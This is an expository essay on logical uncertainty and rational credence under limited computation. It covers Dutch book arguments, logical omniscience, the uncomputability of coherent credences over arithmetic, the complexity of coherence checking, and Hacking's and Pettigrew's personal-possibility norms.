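# Logical Uncertainty and Decisions Under Limited Computation

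## What logical uncertainty is

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who has the full code of a computer program and understands every line may still not know what the program will print, because running it would take too long. The standard theory of rational belief, which is based on probability, doesn't allow for this uncertainty because it assumes that anyone who knows the code also knows the output.

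*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a black box to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. A ball enters the box through one chute, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (an elaborate chain of ramps, levers and pulleys), and comes out through one of two other chutes. An observer can't say where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine is in the box. Her uncertainty is empirical because it concerns which world she is in, and she has to look to remove it. A colleague has the complete blueprint and knows all the mechanics he needs, but the machine has too many parts for him to trace the ball's path before it drops. His uncertainty is logical because he could in principle remove it by thinking for long enough,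 without observing anything further.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes the same test for telling the two apart. Thought alone cannot reveal how an unseen coin landed, but it can and should change one's beliefs about what a known algorithm will output. Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. A chess player is unsure what her opponent is planning and whether the position in front of her is a forced win, although the rules and the board already determine the answer to the second question. Soares and Fallenstein think almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, because it arises whenever someone works out the consequences of a plan or the implications of an observation.

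The stock example in the literature is a remote digit of pi, such as the one in decimal place 10^100. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people who consider the question will find each of the ten possible values about equally likely, which makes the chance that the digit is even one half. Yet the digit has a fixed value, which a short program would print given enough time, and its parity has a proof from ordinary arithmetic. Nobody has the computing power to find out. When Yuan wrote, nobody had even proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread in the long run, so the guess of one half rested on a conjecture. It still looks like the right guess. Someone who felt nearly certain for no reason that the digit was a 9 would be reasoning badly even if it turned out to be a 9.

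Mathematicians make finer judgments of the same type. The prime number theorem suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that a large number N is prime, before anyone has tried dividing it. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. Mathematicians also hold opinions about famous conjectures. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues could cite the Riemann hypothesis as a statement with a good deal of evidence and no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day, using several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis had followed from the axioms of mathematics all along, but people had not worked out enough of what those axioms imply.

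### Credence and the Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesian epistemology, the dominant theory of how credences ought to behave, has two core rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. At any one time, credences should obey the axioms of probability:

- no credence is below 0;
- a logical truth has credence 1;
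- if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

The other rule, conditionalization, is for updating credences after learning some evidence E. One sets the credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. The new credence in a hypothesis H is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

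The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that for an agent with credence 0.75 in A, $75 is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. If she also has credence 0.30 in not-A, she breaks the axioms because the two credences add up to 1.05 instead of 1. She will pay $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose her money.

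As in the example, there is a Dutch book for any set of betting prices that violates the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the case for the axioms needs both results, since there would be little reason to obey them if doing so gave no protection. It also warns against reading the argument as a forecast of actual losses, since an agent can decline to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker. The sure loss is meant to reveal a defect in the credences themselves.

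### Coherence and logical omniscience

De Finetti called credences coherent if they avoid the Dutch book. In work on logical uncertainty, the word more specifically means that credences obey the probability axioms and give probability 1 to everything provable in some background theory, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic. Yuan gives three conditions that are enough to make credences coherent if the theory's axioms have probability 1. A trivially true statement has probability 1. Equivalent statements have the same probability. For any statements A and B, the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

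These conditions rule out a credence of one half that the digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, then "the digit is even" is a theorem, equivalent to a triviality such as 1 + 1 = 2, so it must have probability 1, and if the digit is odd, the statement must have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result from the probability axioms' requirement that P(A) be no greater than P(B) whenever A implies B. Any true statement about a digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

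The assumption at work is logical omniscience: the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. I. J. Good had already noticed the difficulty by 1950. Coherence does leave room for some uncertainty about mathematics, but only about statements that the background theory neither proves nor refutes. On everything the theory settles, however long the shortest proof, a coherent agent already has the answer. (Whether a computer could even approximate such an agent is a separate matter, on which there are impossibility theorems.)

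An agent that is uncertain about a logical fact can fall victim to a Dutch book. Suppose that the remote digit is odd and that an agent, not knowing this, prices a $1 bet on either parity at 50 cents. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd. The agent is sure to lose 50 cents, because there is no possible world in which the digit is even. The same price would be safe for a fair coin, which could land either way. The bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, a point that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. To be safe from every Dutch book of this sort, an agent would have to be logically omniscient.

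This does not seem to make a credence of one half irrational, since neither the agent nor anyone else could have foreseen the loss without doing the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must post odds on a statement that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. She might do better by naming 0 or 1 at random, because an extreme price has some chance of being right, while anything in between is certain to lose to an informed opponent. Even if that is the better way to bet, her evidence can still support an intermediate degree of confidence, and 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty when she has no idea at all. The argument depends heavily on what "guaranteed loss" should mean, and in 1967 Ian Hacking proposed weakening the argument for reasoners with limited powers of deduction.

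### Where updating relies on omniscience

The assumption does its work well outside pure mathematics. Bayes' theorem, the usual tool for learning from evidence, states that

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The term P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so assigning it a value requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Suppose the black box contains one of two machines, equally likely, and that the first would send the ball to the top chute and the second to the bottom. An observer who can trace both mechanisms sees the ball come out at the top and knows which machine is inside. An observer who has both blueprints but cannot trace either might put P(top | machine) at one half for each. After seeing the ball come out at the top, she still gives each machine a probability of one half, because she does not know which one the observation favors.

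Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts at a rate that Newton's theory did not explain. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied the observed rate, and he became more confident in his theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he had collected no new astronomical data, and on the usual reading of conditionalization, credences don't change without new evidence. Most people would say that Einstein was right to change his mind and that the rule leaves something out. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

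One natural fix is to let Einstein conditionalize on the logical fact he discovered, that the theory implies the data. David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, gives an example in the discussion below Yuan's essay. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend tells you that if you set the height to zero, your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check. If your prior probability that the formula was wrong but would still pass was 0.1, then the probability of a pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and your new credence in the formula is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

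The calculation is ordinary Bayes and the answer is sensible, but the starting probabilities are not coherent. Whether the formula is correct and whether it passes the check are both mathematical facts, so coherent credences in them would have been 0 or 1 before the friend said anything. Bas van Fraassen made this objection in 1988 to the corresponding repair for Einstein's case, which has to permit exactly the kind of uncertainty that the axioms forbid. Something close to Bayesian reasoning therefore seems to work for logical facts, but the usual foundations do not justify it.

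### Programs as sentences of arithmetic

Researchers usually make the problem precise by translating it into arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Under these axioms, zero is a number and every number has a next one. The axioms also define addition and multiplication, and they allow proof by induction, which means that if a statement is true of zero, and its being true of any number implies that it is true of the next, then it is true of every number.

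Sentences of arithmetic can also describe what programs do. A program is a finite string of symbols, as is the step-by-step record of a run of it, and any finite string can be coded as a whole number. The claim "this program, given the input 7, prints 0" then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of the program that starts from 7 and ends by printing 0. If the program does print 0, PA proves the sentence, because the record can be checked line by line. More generally, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires that the language of the background theory have terms that stand for computations, and that the theory prove that each term has its correct value and no other.

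The black box example has the same form. Soares and Fallenstein note that, given the blueprint, one can write a sentence of PA that is true if and only if the ball leaves by the top chute. The observer's uncertainty about the ball then becomes uncertainty about that sentence, and he has to decide what credence to give it when he can neither prove nor refute it in the time he has.

### Belief and action

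The research problem has two parts. The first is to say what credences a bounded agent, one with finite time and memory for reasoning, should have in statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Even without omniscience, the agent's credences should satisfy some constraints. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program that takes a number and outputs a number, and the two claims that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. An agent that has not run the program may be unsure of both claims, but once it notices that they exclude each other, its credences in them should add up to no more than 1. It is hard to say in general which logical relations an agent must respect, and how soon, when it cannot respect them all.

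The other part concerns action. Standard decision theory gives an agent a set of options and a utility for each possible outcome, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the agent should take the option for which this sum is highest. Let a ticket that pays $1 if the remote digit of pi is even cost 40 cents, and let utility be money. With a credence of one half, buying has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 cents, and declining has a value of zero, so the agent should buy. (Computing the digit first would be a further option, with a cost of its own.)

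The recipe requires the agent to judge, for each option, what would happen if it took that option. Soares and Fallenstein argue that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this when the agent is itself a deterministic program. Such an agent will take exactly one action, and which one it takes is a fact about the output of a known program, just like the parity of the digit. To evaluate any other action, it has to consider what would happen if its program had an output that it does not have. Coherent probabilities don't help, because they assign probability 0 to the false statement A that the program has this output, and the formula for P(X | A) then divides by zero.

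There are six main views of what kind of problem logical uncertainty is. One is that the rules of rational credence need revising because they demand what no finite reasoner can do. A second is that it is a learning problem, in which an agent's credences about unproved statements should improve over time as it finds patterns in what it has already proved. Others, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, turn to computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and ask how good an estimate can be made with limited computation. The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking, and for those who share his concern the central question is how much to think before acting. Some decision theorists consider it a problem in decision theory, because an agent choosing between options must reason about what its own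 program would output. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats logical uncertainty as one consequence of being part of the world one reasons about. An agent could have an exact mathematical description of its universe and still not know most of what the description implies, including what the agent itself will do next.

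## Why limits on computation create the problem

There are two reasons why a reasoner may not know a consequence of what it knows, and discussions of logical uncertainty often run them together. One is cost, which is what hides the remote digit of pi. The other is that for some families of questions, no program answers every question correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can read the code of any other program and always report correctly whether it will ever halt. Patience does not help, because a program that has run for a billion years may stop in the next second or never. (Turing's result is about the whole family. For any single program, one of the two answers is right, and it is trivial to write a program that prints that answer. The trouble is knowing which one to write.)

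### No program has coherent credences about arithmetic

Suppose that P is a credence function that is both computable and coherent, with PA as the background theory. Computable means that some program, given any sentence of arithmetic and any margin of error, halts with a number within that margin of the sentence's credence. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that one could use P to compute a complete consistent extension of PA. This is a set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems, has either A or not-A for every sentence A, and contains no contradiction. The construction goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order:

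1. Take the first sentence, A. Since P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, at least one of them is above zero. Compute both to smaller and smaller margins of error until one estimate is larger than its margin, which shows that the credence is positive. Keep that sentence.
2. Join the sentences kept so far by "and", and call the result K. Its probability is positive. For the next sentence B, P(K) = P(K and B) + P(K and not-B), so at least one of the two terms is positive. Compute both until one of them is visibly positive, and keep B or not-B accordingly.
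3. Repeat for every sentence on the list.

Every step ends after a finite time, so a program can carry out the procedure and report which sentence it keeps from any pair. The program never has to establish that a credence is exactly zero, which no finite number of estimates could do. The resulting set is complete because it has one sentence from each pair. It is also consistent with PA, because the procedure keeps only sentences whose conjunction has positive probability, and any conjunction that PA refutes has probability 0.

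Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, rules out such a program. Let D be a program that runs the procedure on the sentence "D prints 0", which is possible because programs can refer to their own code. If the procedure keeps the sentence, D prints 1, and if it keeps the negation, D prints 0. Either way, D's output makes the kept sentence false. PA can prove what any halting program prints, so PA refutes the kept sentence. But the set of kept sentences was supposed to be consistent with PA, so the function P cannot exist.

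### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, worked with stronger rules. They wanted to model someone who learns from observations, such as a series of coin tosses, but whose hypotheses may need mathematics to state, such as "some program generates this series". Their language is therefore that of arithmetic with extra symbols for empirical facts. Possible worlds can differ over how the thirteenth toss lands, but they all agree on arithmetic, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1. The rules include a requirement from Gaifman's work of the 1960s, now known as the Gaifman condition:

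P(for every n, A(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)).

Under this condition, the credence in a generalization is the value that the credences in longer and longer lists of its instances approach. The condition seems harmless because, if 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers, a claim about every number should be exactly as probable as all its instances together. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from the other axioms whenever all the possible worlds contain the same objects and the language has a name for each object.

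In arithmetic, however, the Gaifman condition removes all uncertainty. The claim that a program M never halts means that, for every n, M has not halted by step n. If the claim is true, PA proves each instance, since each can be checked by running M for n steps. Every finite list of instances then has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the claim itself. If the claim is false, M halts at some step, PA proves that it does, and the claim has probability 0. The probability therefore always equals the truth value, so anyone who could compute it could solve the halting problem.

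The same argument extends to more complex sentences, such as "M halts on every input". Its instances are the claims that M halts on 0, on 1, and so on. The function already gives each instance its truth value, so the limit is correct again. Mercier and colleagues repeat the step for sentences with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". They conclude that the only function on arithmetic that satisfies the Gaifman condition is the one that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. This holds even if the other axioms require certainty only about what PA proves. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formula defines this function either. This is much worse than being uncomputable, since a formula can define even some uncomputable sets, such as the set of programs that halt.

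Gaifman and Snir mention this in passing. Their remedy was to call a probability function definable if a formula gives its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 7 is heads and toss 9 is tails", because those values fix all the others. By that standard, the usual model of a biased coin is computable as long as the bias is a computable number. They call a function dogmatic if it gives probability 0 to a consistent hypothesis, since no evidence can then raise it, and they found that less dogmatic functions have to be more complex. Mercier and colleagues object that the remedy defeats the purpose of the rich language, because the part of the function that a formula defines does not cover arithmetic. This objection matters more for logical uncertainty, where the arithmetical sentences are the ones that need credences, than for Gaifman and Snir's subject, learning from experience.

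The problem is somewhat less severe without the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent functions are limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses approach the right values, but the program can't tell when they are close. One construction goes through the sentences in order and adds each one unless PA and the sentences already added refute it. No program can always tell whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume that there is none, keep searching, and correct its list if it finds one. For any given sentence, the corrections eventually stop. The resulting function has only the values 0 and 1, but a weighted average of several such functions has values in between, and these can change with evidence. According to the blog post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Abram Demski had already proposed, in 2012, a coherent assignment that a program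 can approximate in this way.

Mercier and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. No program can approximate the credences with estimates that only ever rise toward the right values. If one could, its rising estimate for not-A would also give a falling upper bound for A, since the two credences add up to 1. The lower and upper bounds for A would then converge on its credence, which would make the function computable, and it is not.

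They conclude that limit-computable credences are of no use to finite reasoners. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. No program can compute such a rate here, because the rate would make the function computable. The conclusion still seems too strong. A program's interim estimates might be good by some standard other than closeness to the limit, and logical induction is an attempt to provide such a standard.

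### The price of learning from instances

The Gaifman condition is attractive because it lets an agent learn generalizations. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) lists desirable properties for an agent's prior credences (those it has before seeing any evidence) in the sentences of a language rich enough for ordinary mathematics. The prior should fit what the agent already knows and reduce to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1. It should also allow Bayesian learning, so that the agent becomes confident of a true generalization as it sees more and more instances of it.

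The last wish comes down to a fraction. A generalization implies its instances, so after n confirmed instances its credence is

P(generalization) / P(first n instances).

Suppose the agent initially gives the generalization a probability of 0.2. If its prior probability that the first n instances all hold falls toward 0.2 as n grows, seeing those instances raises its probability for the generalization toward 1, and the agent learns. If that prior probability levels off at 0.25, its probability for the generalization never exceeds 0.8, however many instances it sees. The remaining 0.05 of the prior belongs to worlds in which the generalization holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on but fails for some "number" that comes after all of these. PA has models with such numbers, so coherence alone permits this kind of prior. Demski's 2012 prior has this defect.

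The agent therefore needs both the Gaifman condition, which closes the gap, and a starting credence above zero. Hutter and colleagues call the second requirement the Cournot condition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot. Roughly, it requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some world whose objects the language can name. They prove that a prior can confirm every generalization that holds in such a world if and only if it meets both conditions, and that such priors exist. But on arithmetic, such a prior assigns probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, for the reason already given, so no program can approximate it even in the limit.

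At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Demski examined what happens if an agent learns only the simplest generalizations. These are Π1 sentences, such as "M never halts", whose instances a program can check one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes their result: with some plausible coherence properties, confidence in true Π1 sentences forces arbitrarily low probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences. "M halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, because it has the form "for every input there is a step at which M halts".

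PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so an agent that learns from instances has to give all such sentences probability 1. It must then give probability 0 to every false Π2 sentence. For example, "M halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence. If M runs forever on input 5, then "M never halts on input 5" is a true Π1 sentence with probability 1, and it implies that the Π2 sentence is false. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01. A program approximating the agent's credences could then sort true Π2 sentences from false ones in the limit, according to whether its estimates ended up above or below 0.005. A standard result of computability theory is that no program can do this for all Π2 sentences, so some true ones must have probabilities below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

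Such an agent would be almost certain that some programs fail on some input when they never do. This is a serious flaw, because probabilities for mathematical claims were meant to prevent confident errors about things one cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the prior of Hutter and colleagues as "quite desirable" and cite Sawin and Demski as showing that nobody can compute an approximation to it.

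### Coherence is expensive even without arithmetic

None of these impossibility results applies to propositional logic, which has only simple sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". One can always answer a question there by checking every truth assignment, meaning every way of making the simple sentences true or false. Coherence is therefore computable in this setting, and the remaining problem is how much computation it takes.

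Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease occurs only in people with at least two of three genes. Studies of patients find each gene in 60% of them. To see whether the numbers are coherent, add up the expected number of genes per patient, which is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If every patient has at least two, the average cannot be below 2, so the doctor's credences are incoherent. (At two thirds for each gene they would be coherent.)

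There must then be a Dutch book, and Finger finds one. The doctor sells a ticket on each gene for 60 cents that pays $1 if the patient has it. She is also certain that out of any two of the genes, a patient has at least one, so for each of the three pairs she pays $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if this is true. She loses money under all eight truth assignments:

| Genes present | Number of assignments | Result on gene tickets | Result on pair tickets | Total |
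|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +$1.80 | −$3.00 | −$1.20 |
| 1 | 3 | +$0.80 | −$1.00 | −$0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | −$0.20 | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | −$1.20 | $0.00 | −$1.20 |

Eight rows are easy to check, but each additional simple sentence doubles the number of rows. Ten sentences need 1,024 rows, twenty need about a million, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years for a hundred sentences, and a person has opinions on far more than a hundred things.

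A cleverer method might avoid the full list, as adding up the genes did. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou prove in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that checking credences for coherence is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution efficiently, even if finding one is hard. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Coherence is in NP because if m credences are coherent, some mixture of at most m + 1 truth assignments produces them, and anyone given that mixture could quickly confirm that it does.

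Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that testing credences for coherence is as hard as any problem in NP. They translate a known hard problem into it, that of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. In the translation, the credences that a given point is red, green and blue are one third each, and the claims that no point has two colors and that no linked points share one have credence 1. If these credences are coherent, every assignment with positive probability is a valid coloring. Conversely, if there is a valid coloring, swapping its colors around in a cycle gives two more, and assigning each of the three a probability of one third produces exactly these credences. A fast test for coherence would therefore quickly determine whether any given network can be colored this way. The difficulty comes from the probabilities, because each sentence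 in the construction joins at most two simple claims, and sentences that short are easy to check for consistency when only truth and falsity are involved.

The result is about the worst case. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give an efficient method for credences that link the simple sentences in a tree, without loops, and Finger describes algorithms that avoid writing out the full list of truth assignments. When nothing constrains the simple sentences, a reasoner can even be coherent with little computation by picking one truth assignment and being certain of everything it makes true. But every credence is then 0 or 1, and no evidence can change it. It is much harder to have coherent credences that also reflect what the reasoner knows.

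### Aaronson's case for complexity

The time needed to answer a computable question may matter to philosophers as well as engineers. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) accepts that the difference between 10 seconds and 20 seconds has no philosophical interest, but doubts that this is true of the difference between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size n of a problem. They call a method efficient if the growth is at most polynomial, like n^2, and inefficient if it is exponential, like 2^n. Aaronson thinks this distinction is at the right level for philosophy, because smaller differences depend on details of the machine, and the distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse to separate finding a solution from checking one.

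One of his examples is a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Logicians already knew that no program can decide which sentences are provable. Gödel asked instead about deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always do this by trying every string up to that length, but for n = 1000 there are at least 2^1000 strings, and the search would not finish before the universe ran down. If a machine could do the job in roughly n or n^2 steps, Gödel wrote, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, despite the undecidability theorems. The theorems about computability therefore don't determine how much of mathematics a reasoner can know in practice. This search for short proofs is NP-complete, so Gödel was in effect asking whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem with efficiently checkable solutions also has an efficient method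 for finding them. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assumed the answer is no.

Aaronson applies the same idea to logical omniscience, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same answer. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge consists of having an efficient method for answering an infinite family of questions. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring, which explains the difference.

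An agent can also draw every consequence of this kind of knowledge without being omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed axioms for efficient computation, which start with simple operations such as addition and multiplication and allow restricted ways of combining them. Every function built this way can be computed in polynomial time, so an agent that has mastered all of them still cannot compute everything.

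Aaronson himself raises several difficulties. An agent that could already compute every such function would seem to have no new algorithms to learn. Any question also belongs to many families, some harder than others. Whether 432,150 is composite is hard as an instance of "is this large number composite?" but easy as an instance of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?" Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10^60 steps, and because that number is fixed, a theory about growth rates does not explain why nobody can play perfectly. He thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience, except in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

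The difficulty about fixed numbers matters especially for credences, because a bet on a digit of pi concerns a single digit. We can place that question in a family by asking for the nth digit of pi. Writing n = 10^100 takes only 101 digits, but the usual methods need at least about 10^100 steps to find the answer, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the question. This explains why the agent doesn't know the digit, but not yet why its credence should be one half rather than some other number.

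### What unlimited time would leave

Researchers often describe logical uncertainty as a problem for bounded agents. One way to test this is to consider an agent that can compute for as long as it likes but must always answer eventually. It could work out any digit of pi, play perfect chess and check any finite set of propositional credences for coherence. If told that Peano arithmetic either proves or refutes a sentence, it could search through proofs in order of length until it found a proof or a refutation.

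The agent would still not be coherent. For a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, the search for a proof goes on forever, and the agent has no general way to recognize such a sentence. It must sometimes stop and assign a credence without knowing whether a longer search would find a proof. A small change to the program D from the earlier proof exploits this. Let D run the agent's entire deliberation about the sentence "D prints 0", then print 1 if the agent's credence is above one half and 0 otherwise. If D prints 1, PA refutes the sentence, so a coherent credence would have been 0. If D prints 0, PA proves it, so a coherent credence would have been 1. The agent's credence is off by at least one half either way. Longer deliberation doesn't help, because D runs all of it before printing.

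The description is therefore right about the digit of pi and the other standard examples, where any real agent runs out of time long before undecidability matters. But it is misleading if it implies that a fast enough computer would be coherent. Coherence requires an ability no computer has, such as answering every halting question, and even that ability would not be enough to meet the Gaifman condition.

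## The view that the rules of rational credence are at fault

Suppose a student who has just learned to use truth tables is given the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The formula, called Peirce's law, is true whatever the truth values of p and q, but she can't see that yet. She works through the table's four rows, finds the formula true in each, and grows more confident as she goes. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, because she understands the formula, uses a sound method and is no surer than her checking allows. Yet by the probability axioms her credence should be 1 before she starts, so she is irrational until she finishes the last row.

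Some philosophers conclude that the axioms are at fault. A norm of rationality should separate good reasoning from bad, but the axioms count someone who is reasoning well as irrational. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), compares not knowing the smallest prime above one million with not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He thinks it absurd to call only the first irrational, since both facts take work to find out.

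But there are arguments for the axioms, most importantly the Dutch book argument. Anyone who wants to excuse the student has to show where those arguments go wrong.

### Hacking's personal possibilities

Hacking argued in 1967 that the Dutch book argument uses the wrong set of possible worlds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible world, and the usual argument counts only the logically possible ones. Hacking instead counted the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, and called these personally possible.

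The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who extended Hacking's idea in 2021, defends it by first considering a much stricter standard, on which only the actual world counts. Anyone who backed a losing horse would then be irrational, because declining the bet was better in that world. This standard treats bad luck as bad reasoning. Counting every world that is really possible helps, but the standard is still too strict. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, and someone who doesn't know this might bet that Carmichael was a protégé of the organizer Ella Baker and Ture was not. She loses in every world that is really possible, since they are the same man, but her reasoning may be faultless, because only a better-informed person could have seen that the loss was certain. Pettigrew thinks a bettor's reasoning may also be faultless when only someone who had done a further deduction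 could have foreseen the loss.

A small example shows how this works. Let N be a large number that a person has no time to calculate, and consider three claims:

- A: N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6.
- B: N leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6.
- C: N is divisible by neither 2 nor 3.

Suppose someone has credences of 0.15 in A, 0.15 in B and 0.5 in C, and has not noticed that C is true exactly when A or B is true. A bookmaker buys $1 tickets on A and B from her for 15 cents each and sells her a $1 ticket on C for 50 cents. She is 20 cents down and the payouts can never make up the difference, so by the usual standard she is certain to lose.

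James Joyce's 1998 argument for the axioms is based on accuracy rather than money. Credences are more accurate the closer they are to the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared gaps. If credences break the axioms, some other set of credences is more accurate in every logically possible world. In this example, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.44 are more accurate in every such world.

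| A | B | C | Logically possible? | Result of bets | Inaccuracy of her credences | Inaccuracy of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | yes | −$0.20 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| false | true | true | yes | −$0.20 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| false | false | false | yes | −$0.20 | 0.295 | 0.290 |
| false | false | true | no | +$0.80 | 0.295 | 0.410 |

The other four combinations are also logically impossible, and in each of them she loses money and the alternative is more accurate. Both arguments therefore depend on whether she has ruled out the combination in the last row. If she has, they show that her credences are defective. If she hasn't, then as far as she can tell, she might not lose money and the alternative might be less accurate.

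Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Personal Probabilism. It requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds she has not ruled out. He draws on theorems showing that the betting and accuracy arguments each count against exactly the credences that are not such an average. The woman in the example meets the norm, because her credences are the average of the four rows with weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.2.

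The usual axioms apply again as she works out the logic. Once she sees that C is equivalent to "A or B", her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in either and no higher than their sum. Once she also sees that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must equal that sum. Pettigrew's updating rule is to drop the worlds she has ruled out and scale up the weights of the rest. Without the last row, the weights add up to 0.8, so her credences become about 0.19 in A, 0.19 in B and 0.375 in C.

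This norm might seem to reward laziness, since someone who never does any logic has little to be inconsistent with. Pettigrew, like Hacking, answers with a theorem of I. J. Good's: a person should never expect free information to make her later decisions worse. Thinking takes effort, but someone who expects it to be worth the effort ought to do it, and others can fault her if she doesn't. Savage had asked how to weigh that effort. A logic teacher therefore has less excuse than a first-year student for doubting a textbook law, because she can check it with less effort.

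### Which impossible worlds to admit

The last row of the table describes an impossible world in which neither 2 nor 3 divides N, yet N leaves neither of the remainders possible for such a number. Philosophers disagree about what impossible worlds are. Takashi Yagisawa holds that they are as concrete as our own, while others take them to be sets of sentences or of facts. Pettigrew's argument works with any of these accounts, provided that each world makes every proposition the person has a credence in either true or false.

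Deciding which impossible worlds to allow is harder. If every assignment of truth values counts as a world, every set of credences is permitted, including a higher credence in A than in "A or B". If only the consistent assignments count, the rules again require logical omniscience. A natural compromise is to exclude only blatantly impossible worlds, where the premises of some very easy inference are true and its conclusion is false. But a long proof is a chain of easy inferences, so if the axioms are true in a remaining world, every line of the proof must be true there too, including the theorem. The compromise therefore excludes every world in which a theorem is false, however long its proof. One could consider only chains of up to ten steps, say, but it is hard to see what would justify ten rather than eleven.

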